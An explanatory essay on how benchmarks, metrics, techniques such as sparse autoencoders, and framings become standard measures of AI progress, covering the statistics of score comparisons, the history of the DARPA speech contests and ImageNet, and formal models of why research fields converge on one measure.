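# How research methods become field-wide standards for measuring progress in AI

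## What it means for a method to become a standard

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) need ways to measure progress. They may have to show that a new language model beats the old one, or that a new technique does something existing techniques do not. They usually do this with tests and tools that other people built, and over time a field comes to rely on a small number of them. A *standard measure* is a test, metric, technique or framing that researchers use by default to show progress and that others expect them to use.

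ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs released in 2009, is a well-known case. In a yearly contest built on it, which ran from 2010 to 2017, programs had to name what was in each picture. The best error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), the contest became so central to computer vision that its results served as a measure of the field's progress on image classification in general, not just on ImageNet.

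### Four things that can become standard

The most familiar candidate is the *benchmark*, a fixed task with data and a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems or methods. Freiesleben and Zezulka list four components: a problem to solve, a dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a metric, and a public leaderboard. The problem in MNIST, a benchmark from 1998, is to recognise handwritten digits. Current methods get about 99.87% of them right, so MNIST no longer separates good systems from better ones, a state called *saturation*. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) include adoption in the definition, describing a benchmark as something "picked up by a community of researchers".

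A *metric*, the rule that turns results into a number, can spread without any particular dataset. Examples include accuracy and perplexity, which expresses how well a language model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) that AI developers should adopt perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards.

Techniques can become standard too. The sparse autoencoder, explained below, is a tool for breaking a neural network's internal computations into parts. It becomes a standard measure once researchers use it first and count what they find with it as progress.

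A framing is a way of describing a problem that determines in advance what would count as an answer, and it is the hardest kind of potential standard to notice. Many researchers in *mechanistic interpretability*, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour through its internal computations, describe their task as reverse engineering, as if the trained network were a finished computer program whose source code is missing. Researchers who accept this framing will look for parts and how they connect, and will be less impressed by a method that predicts the network's behaviour without identifying any parts. A framing has no leaderboard, so researchers can't watch scores approach a maximum as they can with a benchmark.

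In practice, researchers adopt tools, metrics and ideas about the problem together. ImageNet came with a dataset, a metric and the idea that recognising many kinds of object was the way to achieve machine vision. Sparse autoencoders came with their own metrics and a view of what neural networks are made of.

### How to recognise a standard

One sign that a method has become a standard is that researchers use it without explaining why. The textbook chapter *Datasets*, from *Fairness and Machine Learning*, gives a reason for this habit. Using a prominent benchmark protects researchers from the suspicion that they picked data that happened to suit their algorithm. A researcher who leaves out the usual test then has to explain why, and peer reviewers may well ask for it, so the test becomes close to a requirement. Freiesleben and Zezulka go further and describe beating the best existing benchmark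 score as the main way to justify a new algorithm in machine learning.

Another sign that a benchmark has become a standard is that companies include it in the table of scores they publish with a new model. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) describes benchmarks as central to the release and marketing of AI products. It cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on the ARC-AGI benchmark.

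The last sign that a method has become a standard is its use in official rules. Under *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which regulators are to evaluate with tools "including indicators and benchmarks". The article names no benchmark. In a study for the European Commission, published in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025) proposed combining several benchmarks that researchers already use, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and HumanEval. If regulators adopted the proposal, a research group's test could end up deciding a company's legal duties.

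All of these are signs of adoption. They don't measure a method's quality or guarantee that everyone runs the test in the same way. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 call for comments from the US standards agency NIST, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge".

### What a score says: two systems and 500 questions

Suppose two language models, A and B, each answer the same 500 school mathematics problems. A gets 400 right (80%) and B gets 415 right (83%). The metric is accuracy, and the answer key is the *ground truth*, the known right answers used to check results. Interpreting B's score also requires a *baseline*, a simple or existing method that a new one must beat for its result to mean anything. If a much older and cheaper program already scores 82%, B improves on it by only one percentage point.

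They also need to know how much of the gap between A and B is luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar ones. A different draw would have produced somewhat different scores. For an accuracy p on n questions, the typical size of that variation, the standard error, is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

The standard error is √(0.80 × 0.20 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points, for A and 1.7 for B. If the two models had faced separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be the square root of the sum of the squares of these two figures, about 2.5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed gap, so it would run from −1.8 to +7.8 points. This interval includes zero, so A could be as good as B, or better.

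But both models answered the same questions, and that helps. A question that is hard for A is probably hard for B, so some of the luck cancels. Suppose the answers break down like this:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 367 | 33 |
| **A wrong** | 48 | 52 |

Only the 81 questions on which the models' results differ help show which model is better. Miller's formula for paired data now gives a standard error of 1.8 points and a narrower interval, from −0.5 to +6.5, that still includes zero.

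These invented numbers are fairly typical. Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and found that on many tests the paired error on a difference is close to the error on a single model's score. At 80% accuracy and 500 questions, a gap between two models therefore has to reach about 3.5 points before chance becomes a poor explanation.

More careful analysis can detect differences that a simpler comparison misses. Wang compared two versions of a model in training on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems. In an unpaired analysis, the difference between them was indistinguishable from noise. In a paired analysis, which compares the models question by question, the difference was 1.7 standard errors from zero, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. When Wang also averaged each question's results over five successive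 snapshots of the models, the figure rose to 3.5. Few benchmark papers include any such analysis. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles presenting language-model benchmarks and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Even if the test had 50,000 questions and B's lead were beyond doubt, it would still be a lead on school mathematics problems. If B's makers claim that B *reasons* better, they are using the score as a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for something they care about but cannot measure directly. A test's *construct validity* is the degree to which it measures the quality it is said to measure, and adding more questions does not provide it. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam taken without a calculator, which uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model could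 do well on such an exam and then fail on the same kinds of problem with larger numbers.

A test can also fail because of its metric. The ImageNet contest allowed each program five guesses per picture and counted the answer correct if any guess matched the label. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that, for a photograph of a miniature schnauzer, the guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" would count as correct. Five sensible guesses would count as wrong if none matched the exact label.

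People often use proxies because there is nothing else to use. Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. That number doesn't directly measure what the model can do, but a developer can count it. The same article requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, for instance as better algorithms get more out of each operation.

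The dispute over perplexity is also about construct validity. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a December 2026 reply to Pachocki, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), called the closely related training loss "an excellent research tool" but saw drawbacks in using it to set a limit on AI development. Training loss describes a model only after the first stage of training, so it does not reflect the later stage, in which developers use reinforcement learning to train the model to solve problems and write code.

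### Measuring a system and measuring a research method

A benchmark score measures one particular trained model, but research papers more often make claims about a method, such as a new network design or a new way of training. The same score can be used to support both kinds of claim, but a claim about a method needs more evidence. A company choosing between two models for a product need not care why one scores higher. To credit the higher score to a new training method, researchers have to rule out more data, more computing power and more patient tuning as the cause, and show that the method also helps elsewhere.

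An ImageNet score was a poor basis for claiming that "this system classifies images with 95% accuracy", but claims that one method was better than another held up rather well, even though they need more assumptions. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test set in 2019, following the original procedure as closely as they could, every model did worse. The drop was equivalent to about five years of progress in the field, according to *Datasets*, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. Freiesleben and Zezulka also report a later experiment by Salaudeen and Hardt, who took six learning algorithms that had raised scores on ImageNet, trained them afresh on a deliberately different collection of images, and found similar gains.

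This is also one of the strongest arguments for shared benchmarks. If a careful attempt to copy a dataset can change scores by as much as five years of progress, groups that each collected their own data could hardly compare their methods.

### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

Researchers can test an image classifier by checking its outputs against labels. Interpretability researchers are usually testing a method that explains a network, and it is much less clear what to check an explanation against.

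These methods analyze *activations*. An activation is the list of numbers a network computes internally at one point while processing an input. In Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, such a list has 2,304 entries and can be thought of as an arrow in a space of 2,304 dimensions. A *feature* is a direction in that space that researchers take to stand for a concept, such as legal language or a negative tone.

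The simplest way to look for one is a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on activations to detect a chosen property. For example, a researcher collects a thousand film reviews already labeled positive or negative, records the network's activation for each, and fits a weight for every entry so that the weighted sum is high for positive reviews and low for negative ones. The researcher then tests the probe on new reviews, whose labels provide the ground truth for measuring its accuracy. A good score shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. The researcher also has to think of the property before training a probe for it.

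A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs neither labels nor a list of concepts. It is a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The idea behind it, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents many more concepts than it has dimensions, and can do so because only a few of them matter for any one input. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the standard form. Write x for an activation and d₁ to dₘ for the directions in the dictionary. The SAE produces an approximation x̂:

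x ≈ x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here b is a fixed offset, and each weight z says how strongly one feature is present. The weights come from an encoder, which multiplies x by a learned table of numbers, adds another offset and, in the simplest version, sets every negative result to zero. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average:

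‖x − x̂‖² + λ( |z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ| )

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on the total size of the weights, which drives most of them to zero. The constant λ sets how heavily the penalty counts relative to the error. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse copy of x. Some newer designs drop the penalty and fix the number of active features directly.

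Two numbers describe the result. *Explained variance* compares the reconstruction error with the error one would make by always guessing the average activation x̄:

1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

A value of 1 means a perfect copy, and 0 means the SAE does no better than the average. *L0* is the number of active features, those with a nonzero weight. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma with a dictionary of 73,728 features and an L0 between 80 and 320, so fewer than one feature in 200 was active at a time. Neither number is very informative without the other. With 2,304 features active at once, even random directions could copy any activation exactly, given a big enough dictionary.

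The loss used to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has no term for concepts. Researchers hope that a dictionary that reconstructs activations from few features will contain the features the network itself uses, but nobody has a list of those features for a real model. Researchers train SAEs to find that list, which may not exist, since the superposition hypothesis could be wrong or only partly right. They can build artificial activations from known features and test whether an SAE recovers them, but this data doesn't come from a language model.

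So the field uses proxies. Besides measuring explained variance, researchers test whether a person or a language model can describe what activates a feature, whether a few features are enough to detect a known concept, and whether changing a feature changes the network's output in the intended way. SAEBench, a published test suite, includes several of these tests. They are reasonable, but an SAE could pass them without having found the network's own features, and checking for that requires an experiment designed for the purpose.

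### What different kinds of evidence can show

Historical records and case histories show the order of events and sometimes the mechanism: who released what, who adopted it, and what reasons they gave. They cannot show what the field would have done if a prominent group had published something else. Formal models can in a sense show this, because they specify the conditions under which researchers who each act sensibly will converge on a single measure, but they don't establish whether AI research meets those conditions.

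The number of papers that use a method shows how widespread it is. It is easy to read too much into these counts, because researchers may use a method in order to criticize it, and a method may be popular because it works. Surveys can distinguish what researchers believe from what they publish.

Establishing a measure's validity requires controlled experiments and audits, which test whether it tracks what people think it tracks. A measure can fail such a test and still have spread for good reasons, such as the lack of a better one at the time. Safety tests in use belong with the case histories, although their scores may affect whether a company releases a model, which gives the company a stake in the result.

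## The historical record: how shared tests came to define progress

AI researchers had no standard measures of progress for roughly the first 30 years of their field. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces how the field acquired them, in a history covering 1955 to 2021. It draws on archives, 45 interviews and counts of about 90,000 papers from 14 leading conferences. The interviewees include government officials who introduced the shared tests and prominent critics of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. The history relies on a contrast between two ways of judging research.

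In *organic evaluation*, researchers judge work slowly. A few reviewers decide whether to publish a paper, and over the following years other researchers build on it or ignore it. They weigh many qualities, such as originality, simplicity and cost, without combining them into a total score. In *formal evaluation*, people judge work by one or a few agreed numerical measures, as in a clinical trial. This gives a quick result that outsiders can understand, but someone, often the funder, has to choose the measures in advance.

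Most sciences use organic evaluation for basic research and formal evaluation for applications. Koch and Peterson argue that AI is unusual because formal evaluation took over nearly the whole field.

### Rival theories without agreed tests, 1955 to 1987

The researchers who founded AI at a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College disagreed about what intelligence was. John McCarthy thought it was logical reasoning. Marvin Minsky thought it would emerge from many simple modules working together, and Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wanted to imitate how people solve problems. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist working separately, built networks of artificial neurons.

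Early AI researchers tested their ideas on "toy problems" such as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle or stacking virtual blocks. Success on these rarely carried over to larger problems, because the number of possibilities to search grew exponentially. Koch and Peterson argue that organic evaluation couldn't sort the good ideas from the bad either, because the rival groups did not agree on what a good theory would look like.

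For a long time this did little harm to their funding. DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, gave a few elite laboratories two to three million dollars a year with few conditions. Its programme managers often lacked the expertise to assess the work. According to a history DARPA commissioned, they relied partly on how confident a speaker seemed and how the other grant holders in the room reacted.

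In the 1980s, companies invested heavily in expert systems, programs that reasoned from if-then rules written by hand. These worked only on narrow problems. The market and research funding both collapsed late in the decade, in what people now call an AI winter.

At least one group of researchers had used a shared test much earlier. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) describes how Highleyman and Kamentsky, at Bell Labs, asked 50 people to write out the alphabet and the ten digits, and put the resulting 1,800 characters on punch cards. Highleyman then offered copies to anyone who paid for reproduction and postage. A method whose inventors had reported 78.4% accuracy got only 19.6% on this data. One of those inventors, Bledsoe, later trained a system on 40 of the writers and tested it on the other ten, probably the first time anyone had split a dataset this way. So the main technical ideas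 behind benchmarks existed by the 1960s, but the field had no funder that insisted on their use.

### The common task method

Speech recognition had a particularly bad reputation with funders. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, compared its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and US agencies gave the subject little money for most of the next 17 years. Koch and Peterson credit Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager, with proposing a way back in 1985, and a colleague, Charles Wayne, with putting it into practice. Orr and Kang give the credit to Wayne alone. The *common task method*, as it became known, works like this:

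1. A sponsor picks a task and defines it in detail. DARPA's was to turn recorded sentences into text.
2. Every team receives the same training data, here recordings with correct transcripts, and uses it to build a system.
3. A neutral body keeps other recordings back for the test. DARPA used the National Bureau of Standards, which became NIST in 1988.
4. Each system transcribes the test recordings, and software scores the output against the correct transcripts.
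5. The sponsor ranks the systems. In Koch and Peterson's account, the winner got the grant.
6. The teams explain their methods to the sponsor and to one another. The lecture slides *Language resources, intelligence, and community* (2018) present this as a condition of taking part.

Some contests use human judges instead of automatic scoring. In machine translation, as Graham explains in a chapter for the OECD, large numbers of people judge the translations without knowing which system produced them.

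With this method, programme managers could see whether a project was working without having to understand a theory or trust the person explaining it. They could also show their superiors a graph of falling error rates. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, claim that nobody in America could have funded any other kind of programme at the time. The claim is hard to check, and Church was recalling events in his own field, but it fits the other accounts.

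Many researchers disliked the arrangement at first, and one compared it to being back in first grade. But Orr and Kang report that researchers were soon testing their own systems every hour, and that some laboratories joined the contests without any DARPA money. A talk abstract from AAAS (2011), the American science association, suggests why these laboratories joined. The contests began as insurance against fraud, but they turned out to be a very good way for laboratories to learn from each other and made it easier for newcomers to enter the field.

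### The speech contests

The main metric in the speech tests was the word error rate:

(substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words actually spoken

If a speaker says eight words and the system gets one wrong, leaves one out and adds one, the error rate is 3/8, or 37.5%. The scoring software has to line up the system's transcript with the correct one before it can count errors, which produces some odd results. For example, writing "is not" for "isn't" counts as two errors on one word.

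In Koch and Peterson's account, the first contest, in 1987, was between a Carnegie Mellon University system built on hand-written rules and a system from the company BBN that used a *hidden Markov model*. Such a model treats speech as a chain of unseen states and learns from recordings how likely each state is to follow another and to produce a given sound. Linguists had dismissed these models as "dumb engineering". BBN's system narrowly won, and the next year, with five more teams invited, the statistical approach won easily. Koch and Peterson see this as the point when, after years of argument, a crude number settled the dispute.

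The official record of the tests makes the 1987 result look much less conclusive. *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures* (Pallett, 1988) reports that BBN's system was "speaker dependent", meaning it was trained on the voices used to test it, and that its recorded test was 100 sentences from four people. About a month later, Carnegie Mellon reported results on a different 100 sentences from ten people, for the harder task of speaker-independent recognition. Both laboratories also tested their systems on live speakers, but the recorded tests were not a fair comparison of rules with statistics. The organisers did not choose a single set of 300 sentences for both kinds of system until June 1988, so the second year's result deserves more weight. By then Carnegie Mellon had a new system, Sphinx, which also used hidden Markov models.

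Pallett's notes also show how much work it took to make the tests fair. Eight of the 12 speakers chosen for June 1988 also appeared in data that teams might have used for training, so researchers met a month before the test and agreed on a standard training set of 72 other speakers. For the October 1987 test, the organisers had reused sentences that BBN's system got wrong in March, hoping to demonstrate progress, but nobody completed the analysis.

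The organisers knew the scoring had flaws. In a simulation of a very poor system that left out 26.9% of the words, the scoring software put the figure at 0.16%, because it counted most omissions as substitutions. It was much more accurate for good systems. Results also depended on whether the test used a grammar that limited which words could follow which. In October 1987, the best systems got about 96% of words right with the grammar, while a typical figure without it was nearer 20%.

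As systems improved, the organisers made the task harder. The first tests used a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. *DARPA February 1992 Pilot Corpus CSR "Dry Run" Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, 1992) reports that DARPA's researchers had by then planned a much larger collection based on the *Wall Street Journal*. The tests later moved on to broadcast news, where *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reports that the lowest error rate fell from 16.2% to 13.5% in a year. An error rate of 13.5% on broadcast news was a greater achievement than 6.5% on a 1,000-word vocabulary, so error rates measure progress only within each task.

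DARPA also funded TIMIT, a speech dataset from the same period that became a benchmark. Its 630 speakers were mostly employees of Texas Instruments. *Datasets* notes that 70% of the speakers were men and about 92% were white, and that early speech recognition systems worked less well for some groups than for others.

### One number, many methods

Researchers in other parts of AI copied the speech contests during the 1990s and 2000s, and companies began to sponsor their own. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could predict customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system. The winning entry combined 104 algorithms, and Netflix never used it, because the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering effort.

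Yet for about 25 years researchers competed on accuracy without settling on one method. Decision trees, Bayesian models, neural networks and others were each in fashion for a time. Koch and Peterson argue that this was because the methods were about equally accurate on the small datasets and slow computers of the time, and because reviewers and theorists still cared about qualities other than accuracy. Papers often included a *learning curve*, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, so methods that could learn from little data got credit for it. Shared tests alone did not produce a *methodological monoculture*, a state in which one approach and its way of measuring success crowd out the alternatives.

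### ImageNet and deep learning, 2012 to 2021

ImageNet was far larger than earlier academic image datasets. Its creators searched the web for pictures matching thousands of nouns, and about 49,000 online workers in 167 countries checked the results. ImageNet's yearly contest used about 1.3 million pictures from 1,000 of the categories, including 118 breeds of dog.

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet competition with an error rate more than ten percentage points below that of its nearest competitor. Its design was close to that of a network Yann LeCun had built in 1989. The main difference was that AlexNet had 60 million adjustable numbers, or parameters, while LeCun's network had about 10,000. Its makers could train a network that large because they used graphics processors, chips designed for video games that do many calculations at once. The win probably did not depend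 on the particular pictures in ImageNet, because the ranking of models stayed much the same when other researchers later rebuilt the test set.

Papers on neural networks multiplied from 2013. Koch and Peterson's counts show that the number of papers on the other methods held roughly steady, so their share fell only because the field was growing fast.

Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks and deep learning then strengthened each other. A later version of their paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, calls the relationship a "symbiosis". In their account, researchers needed a top accuracy score to publish in the best places. The safest way to get one was to make a network larger and give it more data, which reliably raised accuracy. But large networks did badly by most other standards. They used enormous amounts of data and electricity, existing theory did not explain why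 they worked, and nobody could say how they reached their answers. Reviewers who might once have asked for an explanation or a proof had little to judge except the score, which made benchmarks even more important. Technology companies, which had the most data and computing power, also had good commercial reasons to continue.

The first half of this argument is well supported. The claim that opaque models weakened other kinds of judgement has thinner evidence, mostly interviews and public remarks. In 2017, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht used a prize speech to compare deep learning to alchemy. LeCun replied that avoiding methods that work, just because theory has not caught up, is like looking for lost keys under a street light. Both sides accepted that theory had fallen behind, but the exchange doesn't show whether reviewers changed their standards because of it. Koch and Peterson also describe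 top benchmark scores becoming a requirement at major conferences before 2012, so opacity can't explain why benchmarks first became so important, though it may have removed some remaining checks.

They credit this narrow way of working with AI's most dramatic progress, and consider it impossible to say whether it is better or worse than ordinary basic science.

### Did shared tests delay good ideas?

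If researchers judge every new method by its current score, they may abandon one that would later have outperformed the others. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) say in *Position* that this has happened at least twice. The claim is part of their broader argument about ideas that turn out to have new uses.

Their first example is the neglect of neural networks around 2000. Many researchers had moved to *support vector machines*, which separate two classes of data by finding the boundary with the widest gap on either side. Lotfi and colleagues say support vector machines looked stronger on the benchmarks of the time, and that switching to them was sensible then but misleading in the long run.

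In 1999, nobody could have concluded from MNIST, the handwritten-digit benchmark, that neural networks were a worse method than support vector machines. *Datasets* reproduces the leaderboard from February of that year, when the best neural network had an error rate of 0.7% and the best support vector machine 0.8%. On 10,000 test images, that is 70 mistakes against 80, a gap too small to rule out chance. LeCun, who kept the leaderboard, had also designed the leading networks and may have tuned them more carefully than their rivals. Support vector machines and related methods took the lead for a while in the early 2000s.

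Researchers had other reasons to drop neural networks, which were slow to train, often needed several attempts, and came with no guarantee of finding the best solution. Support vector machines had attractive mathematical guarantees. Organic evaluation takes these qualities into account, so in this case broader criteria probably hurt the method that eventually won. The benchmark was too small and too easy to show what neural networks could do with more data.

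The second example is machine translation. Researchers had tried neural networks for translation by 1997, but *statistical* systems, which use large collections of translated text to learn which phrases tend to correspond, dominated until neural systems became competitive around 2014. Lotfi and colleagues attribute the delay to the years engineers had spent tuning statistical systems, which meant that anyone with a new approach had to build up comparable tools before getting a respectable score. They accept that benchmarks eventually showed the value of neural translation, and they don't claim that benchmarks had kept it out.

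The rival explanation is that the data and hardware were not ready, and Lotfi and colleagues concede much of this too. The evidence for it is strong in image recognition. AlexNet used a design more than 20 years old, and the main changes since then were better chips and more labelled pictures. Andrew Ng and students showed only in 2007 how much graphics processors could speed up the training of neural networks, and ImageNet appeared in 2009. More enthusiasm for neural networks in 2000 would not have produced either of these quickly. ImageNet was also the basis of a benchmark, so in this case the people building shared tests supplied part of what neural networks had been missing.

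The case for a delay is stronger in translation, because the systems of 2014 also contained new ideas. One was *attention*, which lets a network give more weight to different words of the original sentence as it writes each word of the translation. A larger group of researchers might have found it sooner, but that is a guess, and nobody has shown that such a system could have beaten a statistical one on the computers of 1997.

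Shared tests have held back some ideas, but they have also rescued neglected ones. Hidden Markov models already existed in the 1960s, years before they won DARPA's contests. By 1998, researchers had proposed recommending films with matrix factorisation, which predicts ratings from a few hidden traits of films and viewers, but it took the Netflix leaderboard to convince people that it beat the usual methods.

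### The missing comparison

The effect of benchmarks on AI is hard to isolate because no second field had the same computers, data and money but kept judging work organically rather than by benchmarks. Koch and Peterson's counts of papers don't allow a before-and-after comparison either, because they begin in 1993, six years after the first DARPA contest. Speech researchers adopted shared tests earlier than vision researchers did, and comparing the two might help, but they also worked on different problems.

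Other sciences offer partial comparisons. In 2017 a group of social scientists organised a contest based on a study of disadvantaged families, and the machine learning methods of the time made little headway with the limited data. A shared test is therefore not enough to produce rapid progress. Structural biologists had long held a contest every two years to predict the shapes of proteins, and the decisive advance came when Google DeepMind entered with a deep learning system, AlphaFold. This suggests that the technology mattered more than the contest, although the contest had supplied the clear objectives and metrics that, as the biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi pointed out, made protein folding a good problem for DeepMind.

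## Theories and models of why a field settles on one measure

Researchers can't rerun the history of AI without benchmarks, but they can model what would make a field converge on one measure by stating assumptions and working out the consequences. Economists and philosophers of science have built such models for science in general, and a few people have applied the ideas to AI. In these models, a field can converge, sometimes on the wrong thing, even if everyone in it behaves sensibly.

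### Shared tests make results easy to compare

The simplest explanation is that sharing a test saves everyone work. The statistician David Donoho, in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), credits AI's rapid progress to what he calls *frictionless reproducibility*. Researchers share their data and code in a form others can use immediately, and they compete on public benchmarks, which he calls challenges. Someone who hears about a new result can start running the experiment, or a variation on it, within minutes.

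Donoho describes what happens when one of these ingredients is missing. Without shared data, nobody can repeat the work. Without shared code, people can see that a method won but can't build on it, as happened in the Netflix contest. Without a challenge, researchers can repeat each other's analyses but have little reason to. A challenge reduces a contribution "essentially to a single number", which other people can check and try to beat.

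One theory is that a field can stay with the same test because each researcher gains by using the test that others already use. Suppose a test is worth its own quality plus 0.1 points for every other researcher who uses it. Test X has a quality of 3 and 50 users, while test Y has a quality of 5 and 10 users. A newcomer gets 8 points from X and 6 from Y, so they pick X, even though everyone would be better off if the whole group moved to Y. Economists call this *increasing returns*. Lotfi and colleagues see the same effect in AI, for instance in the head start that statistical translation systems got from years of tuning.

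Donoho's evidence is mostly his own observation, over almost 50 years, that fields with all three practices move faster. The effect of these practices is hard to separate from that of money and computing power, which AI also had. Ben Recht, whose team rebuilt ImageNet's test set, agrees that the practices work. But in *Metascience of Pull Requests* (Recht, 2025) he complains that people in the field seem more interested in developing statistical tests than in finding out why the practices work.

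In a published reply to Donoho, which Lotfi and colleagues quote, Recht compares machine learning to a huge genetic algorithm, a program that tries many variations at once and keeps the best. Recht argues that the field settles on goals "where hill climbing is possible" and neglects the others. Hill climbing means making small changes and keeping each one that raises the score. If Recht is right, the convenience of shared tests influences which goals a field pursues as well as which methods it uses, and even important goals get less attention if they lack a score that responds to small improvements.

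Convenience also doesn't explain why a field picks one test rather than another. Campolo (2025) argues in *State-of-the-Art* that benchmarking works best when a community accepts a single benchmark and sets its theoretical disputes aside, but points out that scores alone can't explain the initial choice of benchmark. A wish to fit in doesn't always produce a single standard either. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2023) describes a model in which scientists prefer, other things being equal, to do what their neighbours do. The community can split into stable camps with different beliefs and practices, depending on who is in contact with whom.

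### Popular tests attract more users

One answer to the question of which test wins is that people choose whatever is already popular. Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, simulate this. At each step a new evaluator arrives and, with probability γ, publishes a new benchmark. Otherwise the evaluator picks an existing one, and the chance of picking benchmark i is

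Aᵢ^α × e^(−βOᵢ) / (the sum of the same quantity over all benchmarks)

A benchmark's authority, A, goes up by one each time someone picks it. Its "over-fit debt", O, also goes up with each use but fades while people use other tests. The constant β sets how strongly evaluators avoid overused tests. The constant α is 1.5, and any value above 1 rewards popularity more than proportionally. With no penalty for overuse, evaluators would choose a benchmark with 100 past uses over one with 50 about 74% of the time, although it has only 67% of the two benchmarks' combined past uses. The formula doesn't include quality, so a benchmark can come to dominate just by getting ahead early.

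Cebrian and colleagues name three factors that might change the outcome: the rate of new benchmarks, the penalty for overuse, and how quickly the debt fades. In their simulation, they vary the first two and hold the third fixed. They measure concentration by adding up the squares of the benchmarks' shares of authority. This index is 1 if one benchmark has all the authority and near 0 if many have equal shares. One benchmark dominated when almost no new ones appeared, but the index fell below 0.2 once new ones appeared at a rate of about one in 10,000 steps. A heavier penalty made little difference in either case. They also write in the abstract that a rapid inflow of benchmarks can temporarily make coordination harder, but they report no result on this in the section on the simulation.

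The sharp fall is hard to reconcile with the formula. Each run lasts 10,000 steps, so a rate of one in 10,000 adds one new benchmark per run on average. The index can't drop below 0.2 unless at least six benchmarks are in use, and the description of the simulation doesn't give the starting number. A new benchmark would also be slow to catch up, because one with a single use has about one chance in 31,600 of being picked against a rival with 1,000 past uses and no penalty. The threshold therefore deserves little weight, and the paper's own data on real benchmarks show that concentration stayed roughly stable while many new ones appeared.

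Early attention may affect which benchmark becomes the standard. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) compares a benchmark's early citations to the first shares of a post that goes viral, and adds that an old test can suddenly become popular when an influential paper uses it. For example, a test of whether a network can match verbs to their subjects became popular after researchers used it to show that recurrent networks, an older design, handled nested sentence structure better than transformers, the design behind today's language models.

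### Dropping the better option too early

A field can also settle too soon because its members learn from each other. In the early 1990s, the philosopher Philip Kitcher asked how a scientific community should divide its work between rival approaches. If everyone picks the approach most likely to succeed, nobody develops the alternative, which may turn out to be right.

Competition for credit can keep researchers from all choosing the same method. Suppose 30 researchers choose between a method with a 60% chance of working and one with a 30% chance, and those who back a successful method share the credit for it equally. If all 30 choose the first method, each can expect 2% of the credit for a success. The first to switch to the second method can expect 30%. Researchers keep switching until 20 work on the first and 10 on the second, when each can expect 3%. Kitcher's own models are more elaborate.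 Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) reports that the philosophers Kitcher and Michael Strevens concluded that science's existing way of giving credit serves it well.

A standard measure could upset this balance. If conferences and employers give credit for current scores, researchers have less reason to choose the less developed method, because they get no credit for working on it until it catches up.

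Zollman asks whether scientists should always hear about each other's results. In his example, four medical researchers compare a new treatment with an old one that they already understand well. They put the probability that the new one is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each works on the treatment they think is better, so only the last two test the new one. The new treatment is in fact better, but both experiments happen to come out slightly against it. Each result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so the chance of getting two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. All four researchers hear both results and update their beliefs correctly. The most optimistic drops from 0.66 to 0.46, and everyone goes back to the old treatment. Work on the old treatment gives no information about the new one, so nobody ever finds out that the new one is better.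 If the most optimistic researcher had not heard about the other experiment, their estimate would have been about 0.56, and they would have tested the new treatment again.

Zollman then simulated groups of researchers with different patterns of contact. Groups arranged in a ring, where each person hears only from two neighbours, reached the right answer more often than groups where everyone hears from everyone, but they took much longer. He found the same trade-off between speed and reliability when he tested every possible network of three to six people, with 10,000 runs each. In sparse networks, a run of bad luck misleads a few people, while the others carry on and may later correct them.

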